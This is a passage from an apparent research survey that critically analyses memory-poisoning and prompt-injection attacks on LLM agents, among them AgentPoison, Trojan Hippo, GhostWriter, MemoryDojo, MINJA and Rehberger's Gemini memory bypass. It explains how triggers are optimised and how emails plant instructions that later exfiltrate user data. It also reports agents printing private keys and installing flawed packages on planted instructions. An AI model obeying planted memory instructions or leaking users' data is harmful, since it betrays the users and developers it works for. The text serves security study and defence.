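1. **Initialization.** A language model writes a short phrase related to the agent's task. This gives the search a readable starting point.
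2. **Gradient approximation.** The program picks one token of the phrase at random and estimates how the combined loss would change with each possible replacement. It keeps the most promising 500.
3. **Filtering.** The program draws 100 of these at random, favoring those that read well in context. It then drops any that make the target action less likely than in the previous round, unless they still meet the limit *η*₁.
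4. **Beam update.** The program keeps the best remaining phrases by the combined loss and returns to step 2, until the phrases stop improving.

The estimate in step 2 comes from HotFlip, a 2017 method for attacking text classifiers. Inside the encoder, each token has its own list of numbers. The gradient of the loss with respect to that list shows which direction of change would lower the loss fastest. For a replacement token *t*′ with the list *e*(*t*′), the program calculates

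estimated loss = *e*(*t*′) · ∇(uniqueness + *λ* × compactness)

and prefers the lowest values. One gradient calculation thus gives a score for the whole vocabulary, though only an approximate one, since the gradient describes small changes and a new token is a big one. This step is why the attacker needs to see inside the embedding model.

The filtering is looser than in the formal problem. Chen and colleagues replace the coherence limit with the random draw because, they say, the right limit depends heavily on the data. They relax the target limit because few early candidates can meet it. The finished trigger may therefore break either limit.

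A beam search normally keeps several candidates so that one bad early choice does not spoil the result. *AGENTPOISON*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, lists a beam size of 1 in its NeurIPS version, so the program in those experiments kept a single phrase and improved it step by step. Such a search can get stuck on a phrase that no single substitution improves, even if a much better one exists.

### Why the attack needs no model training

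Backdoor attacks on language models have mostly changed the model, by putting poisoned examples in its training data or editing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Few attackers can do either to a commercial model. AgentPoison changes neither the agent's language model nor its encoder, and uses gradients only to choose the trigger's words.

The attack works because the model imitates the past cases that the agent retrieves. If those cases pair the trigger with a sudden stop, the model is likely to continue the pattern. The backdoor lasts until someone deletes those cases from memory.

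Chen and colleagues built the poisoned entries in two ways. For the question-answering and healthcare agents, they took an ordinary request, added the trigger, and replaced the correct solution with the target action. Anyone who reads such an entry can see that the solution is wrong. For the driving agent, they picked real cases in which stopping was the right decision and added only the trigger. A reviewer checking whether these past decisions made sense would find nothing wrong except an odd phrase, but the model may still learn to associate that phrase with stopping.

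### The earlier attacks used for comparison

Chen and colleagues compared AgentPoison with four earlier attacks, none of them designed for an agent's memory.

| Attack | Original purpose | How it finds its text | Aims at retrieval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Jailbreaking a chatbot | Gradient-guided token swaps | No |
| AutoDAN | Jailbreaking with readable text | Genetic algorithm | Only after Chen and colleagues modified it |
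| Corpus Poisoning Attack | Getting bad passages into search results | Gradient-guided token swaps | Yes |
| BadChain | Planting a backdoor through examples in the prompt | Asking a language model for a rare phrase | No |

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced GCG in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to find text that makes a model agree to a forbidden request. Chen and colleagues changed its objective to the target-generation loss. The new objective still has no term for retrieval, so GCG may find a phrase that would work well with the poisoned examples but does little to get the agent to retrieve them.

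*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) pursues the same goal as GCG but evolves readable prompts by recombining them. It did badly when optimizing the target-generation loss alone, so Chen and colleagues added a term for retrieving poisoned entries. The resulting triggers were plain commands. Those for the driving and healthcare agents tell the agent to take the target action, so they are closer to direct injections than to hidden triggers. AgentPoison's own triggers contain ordinary words but are not very natural, and the one for the driving agent resembles a garbled safety reminder.

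The Corpus Poisoning Attack is the closest relative. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) wrote passages that a search system would return for ordinary questions, with no trigger at all. For a set *Q* of questions, they looked for the passage *a* that maximizes

(1 / |*Q*|) × Σ *E*(*q*) · *E*′(*a*)

where *E* encodes questions and *E*′ encodes passages. They sorted the questions into groups by similarity and wrote one passage per group, using the same gradient method that AgentPoison later adopted. The method assumes a full set of training questions, as *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes, and relies on the passages also working for questions the attacker has not seen.

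Zhong and colleagues leave the questions unchanged, so they must place poisoned passages wherever questions fall in the embedding space, which may be all over it. AgentPoison uses its trigger to move requests close to the poisoned entries, so a handful of entries can be enough. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful when at least one poisoned passage appeared in the top 20 results. By that measure, one passage succeeded on 84% of test questions from a standard dataset against the weakest retriever, but 50 passages succeeded on only 19% against a more robust one. Because their attacker never has to alter anyone's question, the attack is far more practical on an open site such as Wikipedia or Reddit.

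BadChain supplied the idea of poisoned worked examples. Xiang and colleagues added a trigger to some of the examples in a prompt, along with an extra reasoning step, such as multiplying the answer to a sum by 2.1. When a new question contained the trigger, the model usually added the same step. Across six reasoning tasks, the attack worked 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 85.1% on GPT-3.5, and they concluded that models with stronger reasoning were more susceptible. But in BadChain the poisoned examples are already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to retrieve them. Its triggers are rare phrases chosen to have little to do with the question, and the method doesn't check where they put a request in the embedding space.

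AgentPoison had the highest retrieval success in all the main comparisons, but this is only modest evidence that its search method is better. GCG and BadChain had no retrieval objective, and Chen and colleagues used the Corpus Poisoning Attack to produce triggers, which it was not designed to do. A more informative comparison would give every method the same losses and vary only the search.

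## What the AgentPoison results show

Chen and colleagues tested their attack on three existing agents. One plans a car's path for the next few seconds, one answers general-knowledge questions that take several steps of reasoning, and one writes code to look things up in patient records. They ran each agent on both GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, with each of two kinds of retriever (contrastive and end-to-end), for a total of 12 settings. Developers train a contrastive retriever separately, to place matching texts close together, and an end-to-end retriever jointly with the model that writes the answers.

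| | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 23,000 past driving situations | 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 700 past requests |
| Poisoned entries | 20 (0.09%) | 4 (0.04%) | 2 (0.29%) |
| Trigger | 6 tokens | 5 tokens | 2 tokens |
| Test requests | 250 | 229 | 100 |
| Target action | Choosing a sudden stop | Noting the trigger in its reasoning | Stating that it will delete a patient's data |
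| End-to-end effect | Planned path strays too far from the correct one over three seconds | Wrong or unhelpful final answer | Delete command in the agent's code |

The health-records agent normally starts with four stored examples. Almost every attack succeeded against a memory that small, so Chen and colleagues added 700 more to make the test harder.

### The four measures

- **Retrieval success** is the share of triggered requests for which every entry the agent retrieves is poisoned.
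- **Target action** is the share of those successful retrievals after which the agent produces the target action.
- **End-to-end effect** is the share of all triggered requests that lead to the final effect in the table.
- **Normal accuracy** is the share of requests without the trigger that the agent handles correctly while its memory is poisoned.

The retrieval measure is strict because some agents pick the most relevant of the entries they retrieve, and a single genuine entry might win.

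Averaged over the 12 settings, retrieval success was 81.2%, the target action followed 59.4% of successful retrievals, and the end-to-end effect occurred in 62.6% of triggered requests. Normal accuracy fell by 0.74 percentage points. The end-to-end rate already covers all triggered requests, so multiplying it by the first two rates would be a mistake.

### Checking the headline numbers

The AgentPoison abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80% on each agent, with a loss of normal accuracy under 1% and a poison rate under 0.1%. Averaging each agent's results separately is a quick way to check the success rate.

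| Agent | Retrieval success | Target action once retrieved | End-to-end effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

The 80% figure matches the overall average for retrieval, though retrieval success was below 80% on the question-answering agent. The end-to-end effect never exceeded 72.5% in any of the 12 settings. Later work still repeats the 80% figure as attack success. For example, *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, puts AgentPoison in a group of attacks with 80 to 98% success.

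One agent's poison rate, 2 entries in 700, is almost three times the stated limit. This matters little in practice, because adding two entries to a small memory is no harder than adding 20 to a large one.

The average accuracy loss is 0.74 points only if the settings where accuracy rose count as zero. The plain average is a loss of 0.03 points, so the attack looks even less noticeable than claimed. But accuracy fell by 4.0 points in one question-answering setting and rose by 3.3 in a health-records setting. Poisoning an agent's memory is unlikely to improve its accuracy, so differences of a few points are probably noise.

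The number of test cases is also uncertain. If there were exactly 100 health-records requests, every percentage of the total would be a whole number, but the results include 58.3% and 72.9%. Most of the Llama 3 figures for this agent fit a test of 61 requests, which would give a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

### When an ordinary mistake counts as a success

The question-answering results have a bigger problem. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, retrieval succeeded 66.7% of the time, and the target action followed in 21.7% of those cases. So both happened in about 14% of requests, but AgentPoison reports an end-to-end effect of 72.5%.

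The appendix explains most of this gap. For this agent, any wrong or unhelpful answer counts as an end-to-end success, whatever caused it, and the agent got 49% of questions wrong with no attack. BadChain, one of the earlier attacks used for comparison, had an end-to-end success rate of 45.1% in the same setting, although the retrieved entries were all poisoned 1.2% of the time and the attack never produced the target action.

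After subtracting those ordinary errors, AgentPoison added roughly 20 to 30 percentage points to the error rate in the four question-answering settings. That is still a real effect, but much smaller than the reported rates of 59 to 73% suggest. Even this estimate may overstate the attack's effect, because an odd phrase in a question can cause errors by itself. A proper control would add the trigger to the questions and leave the memory clean.

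The same explanation does not work for the health-records agent, because an ordinary mistake would hardly ever produce a command to delete data. With Llama 3 and the end-to-end retriever, the agent retrieved only poisoned entries 96.7% of the time and announced a deletion in 7.7% of those cases, but the delete command appeared in 68.9% of requests. Perhaps the model copied the command from the poisoned examples without copying the announcement. The GPT-3.5 results for this agent are easier to trust. The rates for retrieval and for announcing a deletion were both above 90%, and the delete command appeared in 54 to 58% of requests.

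### What each part of the attack contributes

Chen and colleagues also removed the four losses from the trigger search one at a time, using GPT-3.5 and the contrastive retriever. Each cell below gives retrieval success, then the end-to-end effect.

| Loss removed | Driving | Question answering | Health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% / 56.8% | 65.5% / 58.6% | 98.9% / 58.3% |
| Uniqueness | 57.4% / 51.0% | 25.5% / 42.0% | 65.6% / 37.7% |
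| Compactness | 63.0% / 54.0% | 38.6% / 47.0% | 82.0% / 59.0% |
| Target generation | 81.3% / 55.1% | 57.1% / 45.9% | 90.2% / 83.6% |
| Coherence | 83.5% / 57.7% | 67.7% / 52.8% | 95.4% / 70.5% |

Uniqueness, which moves triggered requests away from ordinary ones, matters most for retrieval. It also protects normal accuracy the most, although Chen and colleagues credit compactness with that. Accuracy on health records fell from 72.9% to 65.6% without uniqueness, but only to 72.5% without compactness.

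The target generation loss, which is meant to make the agent carry out the attacker's action, is harder to justify. Removing it raised the attack's end-to-end effect on health records by 25 points, too large a change to attribute to chance. The loss helped with question answering and made almost no difference to driving.

The driving column also shows that retrieval success is a poor substitute for measuring the end-to-end effect. Removing uniqueness cut retrieval by 23 points but the end-to-end effect by only 6. With GCG, which is not optimized for retrieval, all retrieved entries were poisoned in only 18.5% of driving requests, yet the end-to-end rate was 37.8%. A mixture of genuine and poisoned entries may sometimes be enough for the attack to succeed, or the gibberish in GCG's triggers may disrupt the planner directly.

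### One entry, one token and other embedding models

In the paper's introduction, Chen and colleagues claim high attack success with a single poisoned entry and a single-token trigger, but they tested these separately. Retrieval success averaged 62.0% with one poisoned entry and a four-token trigger, and was 79.0% with 32 poisoned entries and a one-token trigger. They measured only retrieval and accuracy on normal queries, so neither test shows how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

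The single-entry result also makes it unclear how the definition was applied. If every retrieved entry must be poisoned and the memory holds only one poisoned entry, the attack can succeed only when the agent retrieves a single entry. Either the agent retrieved only one entry in this test, or successes were counted by a looser rule.

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues optimized triggers on one embedding model and tried them on others. They used five models whose internals they could see, plus OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, which they could only query. Triggers generally transferred well, and best between models trained in similar ways. An attacker who guessed wrong about the type of embedding model the victim uses would therefore succeed less often.

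AgentPoison also tests altered triggers in the request while leaving the poisoned entries unchanged. On the driving agent, adding three random letters reduced retrieval from 80.0% to 46.9%, while adding a word had little effect. On the question-answering agent, retrieval oddly rose from 65.5% to between 84.9% and 92.9%, and normal accuracy fell from 65.7% to about 51%. Normal accuracy is measured on requests without a trigger, so changing the trigger should not affect it. These tests probably used a different set-up from the main ones, so the two sets of figures cannot safely be compared.

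### The two defenses in the original paper

A perplexity filter rejects requests whose wording is too improbable under a language model. Perplexity is the exponential of the coherence loss, so AgentPoison's search is already designed to keep it low. Query rephrasing uses a language model to rewrite the whole request in an attempt to destroy the trigger.

On the driving agent, AgentPoison's end-to-end success rate fell from 56.8% to 47.2% with the filter and to 50.0% with rephrasing. The filter worked much better against GCG's gibberish triggers, cutting their rate from 37.8% to 4.6%. On question answering, AgentPoison's rates were 61.2% with the filter and 62.0% with rephrasing, but these again include ordinary wrong answers.

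Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack is resilient to both defenses, but their main table leaves out the health-records agent. The appendix shows that, for that agent, rephrasing cut retrieval from 98.9% to 34.0% and the delete command from 58.3% to 17.0%, with no loss of normal accuracy. A two-token trigger gives a rewriter little to preserve, so rephrasing may work best against short triggers. The results for the other two agents are not enough reason to dismiss it.

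### Later tests on newer models

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the question-answering attack on seven models with a clearer goal, counting the attack as successful only if the agent answered that it did not know. They also reported how often the agent answered correctly, so readers can calculate the attack's success rate under the original, looser rule.

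| Model | Target answer | Any answer except the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35% | 54% |
| Hunyuan-Lite | 26% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16% | 37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 63% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet looks like one of the easier targets under the loose rule but is by far the hardest under the strict one. Success rates also vary so much between models that a single figure for AgentPoison means little without the model's name.

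Even with a fixed target answer, an attack can be scored as successful when it did not cause the answer. In a separate test on conversations of several turns, Zhang and colleagues scored AgentPoison's success at 29 to 72%, even though their retrieval score for the poisoned texts was zero. Something other than those texts must have led the models to say they did not know.

The contents of the knowledge base mattered even more than the model. In plain document retrieval with GPT-4o mini, AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of questions from a standard dataset. After Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts close to the test questions, it succeeded on 5%, mainly because the agent seldom retrieved the poison. A real memory may have fewer good answers to the questions an attacker targets, but the result suggests that sparse memories are easier to poison.

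They also tested RobustRAG, a defense that Wagner co-wrote and that Chen and colleagues had dismissed without trying. It has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers. Chen and colleagues argued that this could hardly help when every retrieved text is poisoned. In the retest, it reduced AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 49% on the same dataset, and to about two-thirds on two others. Two methods that let the model fall back on its own knowledge reduced it to 4% and 8%. Those methods work for general knowledge, but not for information the model has to look up, such as a patient's prescriptions.

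The most recent retest, in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), covers the question-answering agent and, on two hospital datasets, the health-records agent. The table shows end-to-end rates without any defense. Each cell gives the rate for the contrastive retriever first, then the rate for the end-to-end retriever.

| Task | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
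| Health records (eICU) | 100% / 99.5% | 62.5% / 59.9% |
| Health records (MIMIC-III) | 100% / 23.0% | 37.5% / 13.3% |
| Question answering | 60.0% / 88.8% | 80.0% / 60.9% |

The health-records results are strong evidence that the attack still works on newer models. The agent retrieved only poisoned entries every time, so the differences in results must come from what the model does with them. The question-answering results are much weaker evidence because these agents answered only 24 to 34% of normal questions correctly. If wrong answers still count as successes, success rates of 60 to 89% may reflect little more than the agents' poor accuracy.

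Liu and colleagues also tested existing defenses. *A-MemGuard* (2025) compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and discards the memory whose reasoning differs from the rest. Its abstract reports cutting attack success by over 95%. In the retest, it achieved that reduction in 3 of 12 settings, and with GPT-5.4-mini and the contrastive retriever it only reduced the rate on eICU from 100% to 65%, probably because comparing memories helps little when all of them are poisoned. The perplexity filter was inconsistent. It had no effect in that eICU test but cut attack success from 80% to 5% in one question-answering setting.

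Liu and colleagues propose a defense that gradually reduces the weight of suspicious memories, and it kept the end-to-end rate below 4% throughout. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew how the defense identified suspicious entries could try to design poison that avoids detection, but they did not test such an attack.

Neither retest includes the driving agent, so the only results for it are still those with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. The 2026 retest also uses smaller models rather than the strongest available, and its two retrievers date from 2020. Newer memory benchmarks do not fill these gaps because they study weaker attackers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) excludes attackers who can write directly to memory, and Yang and colleagues let the attacker change only one tool result.

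## Testing whether outside content can plant a lasting memory

AgentPoison requires an attacker to write entries directly into an agent's memory, which someone who can only send email cannot do. For an attack by email to work, the agent has to store the harmful text itself and then act on it in a later session. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens in the simulated email assistant from *Trojan Hippo Bench*, by the same team from ETH Zurich, Berkeley and the security company Snyk. The name combines the Trojan horse with the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in long-term memory.

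The attacker sends one email. When the user asks the assistant to read the inbox, some of the email's text ends up in memory. The assistant behaves normally, possibly for months, until the user asks for help with a tax return and mentions their income. It then sends the user's message to the attacker. An ordinary injection can only steal what the assistant can reach when it reads the email, but this one can steal information the user shares later.

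Piet and colleagues assume the attacker knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and memory design, reasoning that a real attacker could build a similar assistant and practice on it. The attacker cannot see inside the model and can tell that an attack worked only by receiving stolen data.

### Three steps that must all succeed

The attacker's text first has to get into memory, and how hard that is depends on the design. With the explicit list, the email has to get the model to call the update tool. With Mem0, the attacker's instruction has to still be there after Mem0 condenses the text into short facts. With RAG, the text is stored if the assistant repeats it in a reply. The sliding context, the baseline with no separate store, needs no extra step because it keeps the whole conversation.

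In Piet and colleagues' published example, the user asks the assistant to print every unread email word for word, which makes it easy for the attacker to get a memory stored. A request for a two-line summary would probably make this harder.

The entry then has to be retrieved at the right moment. This happens automatically with the explicit list, and with the sliding context until the program drops the text. With RAG and Mem0, the entry has to rank among the closest matches to the user's latest message. The retrieved text must also contain both the topic to watch for and the instruction to send the message, because a chunk with only one of them is harmless.

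Finally, the model has to call a tool that sends the data out (exfiltration). Memory helps the attacker because the program typically puts retrieved entries into the system prompt, which developers train models to trust more than tool results. A filter on incoming email has nothing to check in this session because the hostile email arrived long before it.

The user may not notice the attack. In the published example, the assistant emailed a company's cash position to the attacker and then answered the user's question with detailed advice. The only clue was the assistant's remark that it had logged the inquiry under compliance rules. Across tests without a defense, Gemini 3.1 Pro still completed 77.5 to 90% of users' tasks in the sessions where the attack was supposed to take effect.

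### How the researchers wrote and tested the emails

Current models ignore many simple injections, so Piet and colleagues used an evolutionary search to write the emails. The search keeps a varied collection of candidates, sorted by length and by how much they differ from a reference email. In each round, a language model proposes new versions of some candidates, and the program runs the assistant on each version in a fresh environment. A language model then scores each attempt from 1 to 10 and explains what went wrong. Better emails replace weaker ones of a similar kind, and the search stops after a perfect score or a fixed number of rounds.

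The researchers ran this search separately for each memory design and each of five sensitive topics: finance, health, legal matters, tax and identity documents. Each search used one case to find the best email, which the researchers then tested on four new cases with different message templates, names and personal details. This gave 20 test cases for each combination of model and memory design.

Testing on held-out cases shows whether the email works beyond one user's exact wording. It does not show whether the email would work on a different assistant, because the attacker knew this one's system prompt and memory design.

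### Results after 100 ordinary sessions

In the main test, the assistant read the email, went through 100 ordinary sessions, and then received a message on the sensitive topic. An attack succeeded if the attacker received an email containing the user's personal information. The table gives the success rates before the researchers added any of their four defenses.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, using emails written for GPT-5-mini |
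|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Explicit list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Mem0 | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| RAG | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Sliding context | 100% | 60% | 35% |

The near-zero rates without memory confirm that the attack depends on memory. The table is better evidence that every design can fail than of how the designs rank. With 20 cases per design, a difference of five points is a single case. A result of 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 64 to 95%, and even that range assumes the cases are independent.

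Each cell is closer to a test of five emails than of 20 separate attacks, because four cases share each email. With Mem0, the attack on Gemini worked in all 16 cases on four topics and in none of the four cases on identity. All three successes against GPT-5-mini's explicit list were on tax. A low figure may therefore only mean that the search failed to find a good email for some topics.

The attack's success also depends heavily on the order of the ordinary sessions. Piet and colleagues shuffled the 100 sessions into 20 random orders for RAG and for the sliding context. For RAG, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, which is close to the highest possible value for a rate between 0 and 100%, so many orders must have produced nearly total success or nearly total failure. For the sliding context, the standard deviation was 33 points. There the attack always worked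 in 14 of the 20 orders and did much worse in the other six, which implies an average of roughly 80 to 88% instead of the 100% in the table.

The paper also describes the attack as lasting through arbitrarily many sessions, though the tests stopped at 100. This cannot be true of the sliding context, which eventually drops old text. In a separate test, Gemini with a sliding context recalled none of the facts its user had supplied after about a million tokens of other material, so it would presumably have lost a planted instruction too.

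The GPT-5 column comes from a transfer test, in which the researchers reused the emails without adapting them. They expect a full search against GPT-5 would do better, but did not run one because of the cost. The 0% for Mem0 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-5 resists the attack. The 70% for RAG is more informative, since it shows that an attacker can sometimes develop emails on a cheaper model and use them against GPT-5. GPT-5 dates from 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, so these rates may not hold for newer models.

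### Why storage is easy in some agents and hard in others

GhostWriter, the attack in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, also arrives from outside, in an email or a calendar invitation. The message might claim that a colleague has a new address, so that the assistant later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models, after filling each memory with five days of simulated office work. The harmful text got into memory about 98% of the time. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite material before saving it, sometimes dropped it.

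Once retrieved, the planted memory changed the assistant's behavior an average of about 60% of the time, which the paper calls the activation rate. The rate from start to finish may be somewhat lower, since the memory isn't necessarily retrieved every time. The four models tested are also fairly small or old: Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are the oldest, GPT-5.4-mini, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

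In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. These agents keep project memory in plain text files, some of which load automatically at the start of each session. Gadgil and colleagues report that outside content rarely got an agent to overwrite these files, even though the test workspace included instructions to save anything useful without asking.

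However, they tried this only in preliminary experiments and give no success rates. They say such attacks "do not trivially succeed", which leaves open whether an automated search like the one in *Trojan Hippo* would find one that works.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from whether the program or the model decides what to save. In GhostWriter's test agents, the program processes and saves each email, so the model that later acts on the memory has no chance to refuse. Claude Code and Codex, by contrast, have to choose to edit a file. The explicit list in *Trojan Hippo* also depends on the model's choice, and attacks using it succeeded 85% of the time with one model and 15% with another. An assessor should therefore find out whether the agent saves material automatically before relying on the model's judgment.

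Attackers can also change memory files without involving the model. Gadgil and colleagues describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory files. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has since blocked that route. A user might also copy a ready-made instruction file from a public forum. Santos de Moura and Güler (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, point to pull requests, the changes that outside contributors propose to a project. If a developer accepts one that alters a memory file, every later session reads the altered file.

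### Why a stored entry may never come back

*MemoryDojo* measures storage and retrieval separately, so it can show where an attack fails. Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo tasks into 155 long sequences, with each task in its own session. They added the attacker's text to one tool result and checked every later task. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. "Later tasks affected" is the share of later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

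| Memory system | Text stored | Text retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | After automatic refinement of the text | With a long prior history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

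A-MEM and Graphiti stored the text equally often, but A-MEM retrieved it far more often, so checking only what they stored would have made them look equally exposed. A-MEM searches its notes on past sessions. Graphiti also keeps the session, but its search returns short facts about how things are related. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the attacker's instruction.

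Refining the text got more of it into memory with Mem0. With Letta, it mainly made the agent more likely to follow the text once retrieved, raising the rate from 24% to 64%. Some of the text also spread, because an agent that acts on a planted memory may save a record of what it did. The next search can then return both the original and the copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make the instruction look like an established practice.

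For the last column, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. Those sequences also mixed tasks from all four AgentDojo environments, so the column is not directly comparable with the others. But in all five systems, the rates were also lower than for mixed tasks without the earlier conversations. In Letta, the share of later tasks affected fell from about 15% to zero.

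This seems to contradict *Trojan Hippo*, where the attack survived 100 sessions. One likely reason it lasted is that those sessions avoided the sensitive topics. When the user then asked about tax, the memory may have held few genuine entries on it to compete with the planted one. Someone who regularly discusses their finances with the assistant might be harder to attack this way, but Piet and colleagues did not test that.

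The two studies also measure success differently. *Trojan Hippo* checks one later session, in which the user raises exactly the topic the attacker planned for. *MemoryDojo* averages over all later tasks, including many that give the agent no reason to act on the planted text. Its results look much more serious when counted by sequence instead of by task. With a long prior history, Memora's planted text affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences. The second figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs to steal something only once.

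In the MINJA attack, an ordinary user poisons a memory that all users share. How much other entries weakened the attack depended on the dataset. Dong and colleagues started with a nearly empty memory and mixed 15 attack requests about a patient or product with ordinary requests from other users. When they increased the ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one hospital dataset, but stayed above 80% on another hospital dataset and an online shopping task. They suspect that requests in the first dataset are so short and alike that records about other patients crowd out the malicious ones.

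MINJA's success rate averages 76.8% but ranges from 57.0% on the first hospital dataset to 98.9% for a shopping agent running GPT-4o. The paper's consumer example of a shared memory, ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, is unconvincing because the setting lets OpenAI train on a user's content but does not put one user's memories into another user's chats.

The wording of the attack also matters. The GhostWriter researchers reran their scenarios with a standard injection from AgentDojo, designed to hijack an agent immediately. It got into memory about as often as their own text but affected later sessions at most 16.7% of the time, partly because the agents seldom retrieved it. An assessor who tests memory with a standard injection could easily mistake a vulnerable agent for a safe one.

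### What agents do with a planted instruction

Gadgil and colleagues mainly studied what happens once an instruction is already in a memory file, and they planted three themselves. One told the agent to make every new Python file print the user's private login key, another to use an old software package with known security flaws, and the third to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. The table shows how often the agent complied in a single session, with ten trials per cell.

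| Model | Print the private key | Install the flawed package | Recommend the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger model from each company always refused to expose the key but usually installed the flawed package, which looks like a routine project requirement. GPT-5.2's zero for the package is misleading because the model accepted the instruction as legitimate without carrying it out, and in one documented case copied it into the file that loads automatically. Each instruction was in a different file, so the columns do not show which goal is easiest in general.

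A model can refuse an instruction and still leave it in the file. In a longer test with an unrelated session in the middle, Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the instruction was still there at the end of all ten trials. With the credit card rule, Opus recognized a likely injection and offered to delete it, but usually left the file unchanged. Caution about editing a user's files is reasonable, but it leaves the instruction in place for any weaker model that opens the project later. Haiku 4.5 wrote the key-printing code in 60% of first sessions and in all later ones. Gadgil and colleagues think the code already in the project made the second request look normal.

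A warning may not protect the user either. Santos de Moura and Güler planted memory files that encouraged insecure code and gave the agents 36 programming tasks. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. OpenCode, an agent they ran with two other models, mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. Agents sometimes produced vulnerable code even when they identified the file as an attack.

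### Cases in deployed products

*Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published on Embrace The Red in February 2025, describes how security researcher Johann Rehberger planted false memories in Google's Gemini. Gemini generally would not use its memory tool while processing untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a document that made Gemini include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gave a common reply, such as "yes". When he replied, Gemini treated the save as his own request. It stored the claim that he was 102 years old and repeated it when he asked his age.

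Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. Gemini shows a notice when it changes its memory, with a link to the saved entries, so an attentive user could catch the attack. A single demonstration does not establish a success rate, but it shows why blocking the memory tool only while the agent reads a hostile document is not enough, since the document's text stays in the conversation afterwards. Rehberger had already planted false memories in ChatGPT in September 2024, and Techzine reports that chatbot developers restricted long-term memory in response.

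The clearest evidence of memory planting outside research is commercial. Microsoft found 31 companies in 14 industries using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant favorable memories, and tools for doing this are freely available. The companies wanted recommendations rather than private data, which makes these cases similar to the credit card test, in which GPT-5.5 followed the planted rule every time.

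## Searching automatically for prompt injections that work

An agent that ignores one injection may follow the same request in different words, so testing it with a few fixed injections can make it look safer than it is. Piet and colleagues therefore searched automatically for emails that worked, using feedback from a language model on what went wrong in each attempt.

Wang and colleagues released AgentVigil in May 2025. Most of the team, including Song, is at Berkeley. AgentVigil adapts fuzzing, an established method of testing software, for an attacker who learns only whether each attempt worked.

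### Fuzzing ordinary software

A fuzzer feeds a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes and other faults. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024), an earlier tool that applied the method to language models, describes a loop of five steps:

1. The tester supplies some starting inputs, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer selects a seed.
3. It changes, or mutates, the seed to make a new input.
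4. It runs the program on the new input.
5. It checks the result, keeps the input as a new seed if it looks useful, and returns to step 2.

A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's outward behavior. A grey-box fuzzer also records some of what happens inside, usually which branches of the code each input reaches, and keeps the inputs that reach new branches. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *VeriGrey* that OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzing service, has found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects.

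Engineers can fuzz an agent's own code in the same way. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), a grey-box fuzzer called AgentFuzz found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 20 open-source agents. Those were conventional flaws, such as command injection, in the program around the model, whereas AgentVigil searches for text that misleads the model itself.

### Searching with only success or failure

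The attacker in AgentVigil can use the agent as a customer would and change something the agent reads, such as a product review or an email. The attacker learns only whether an attack worked, so an injection that nearly worked looks the same as one that had no effect. If every seed fails, the fuzzer has no basis for choosing among them, and the search is little better than guessing.

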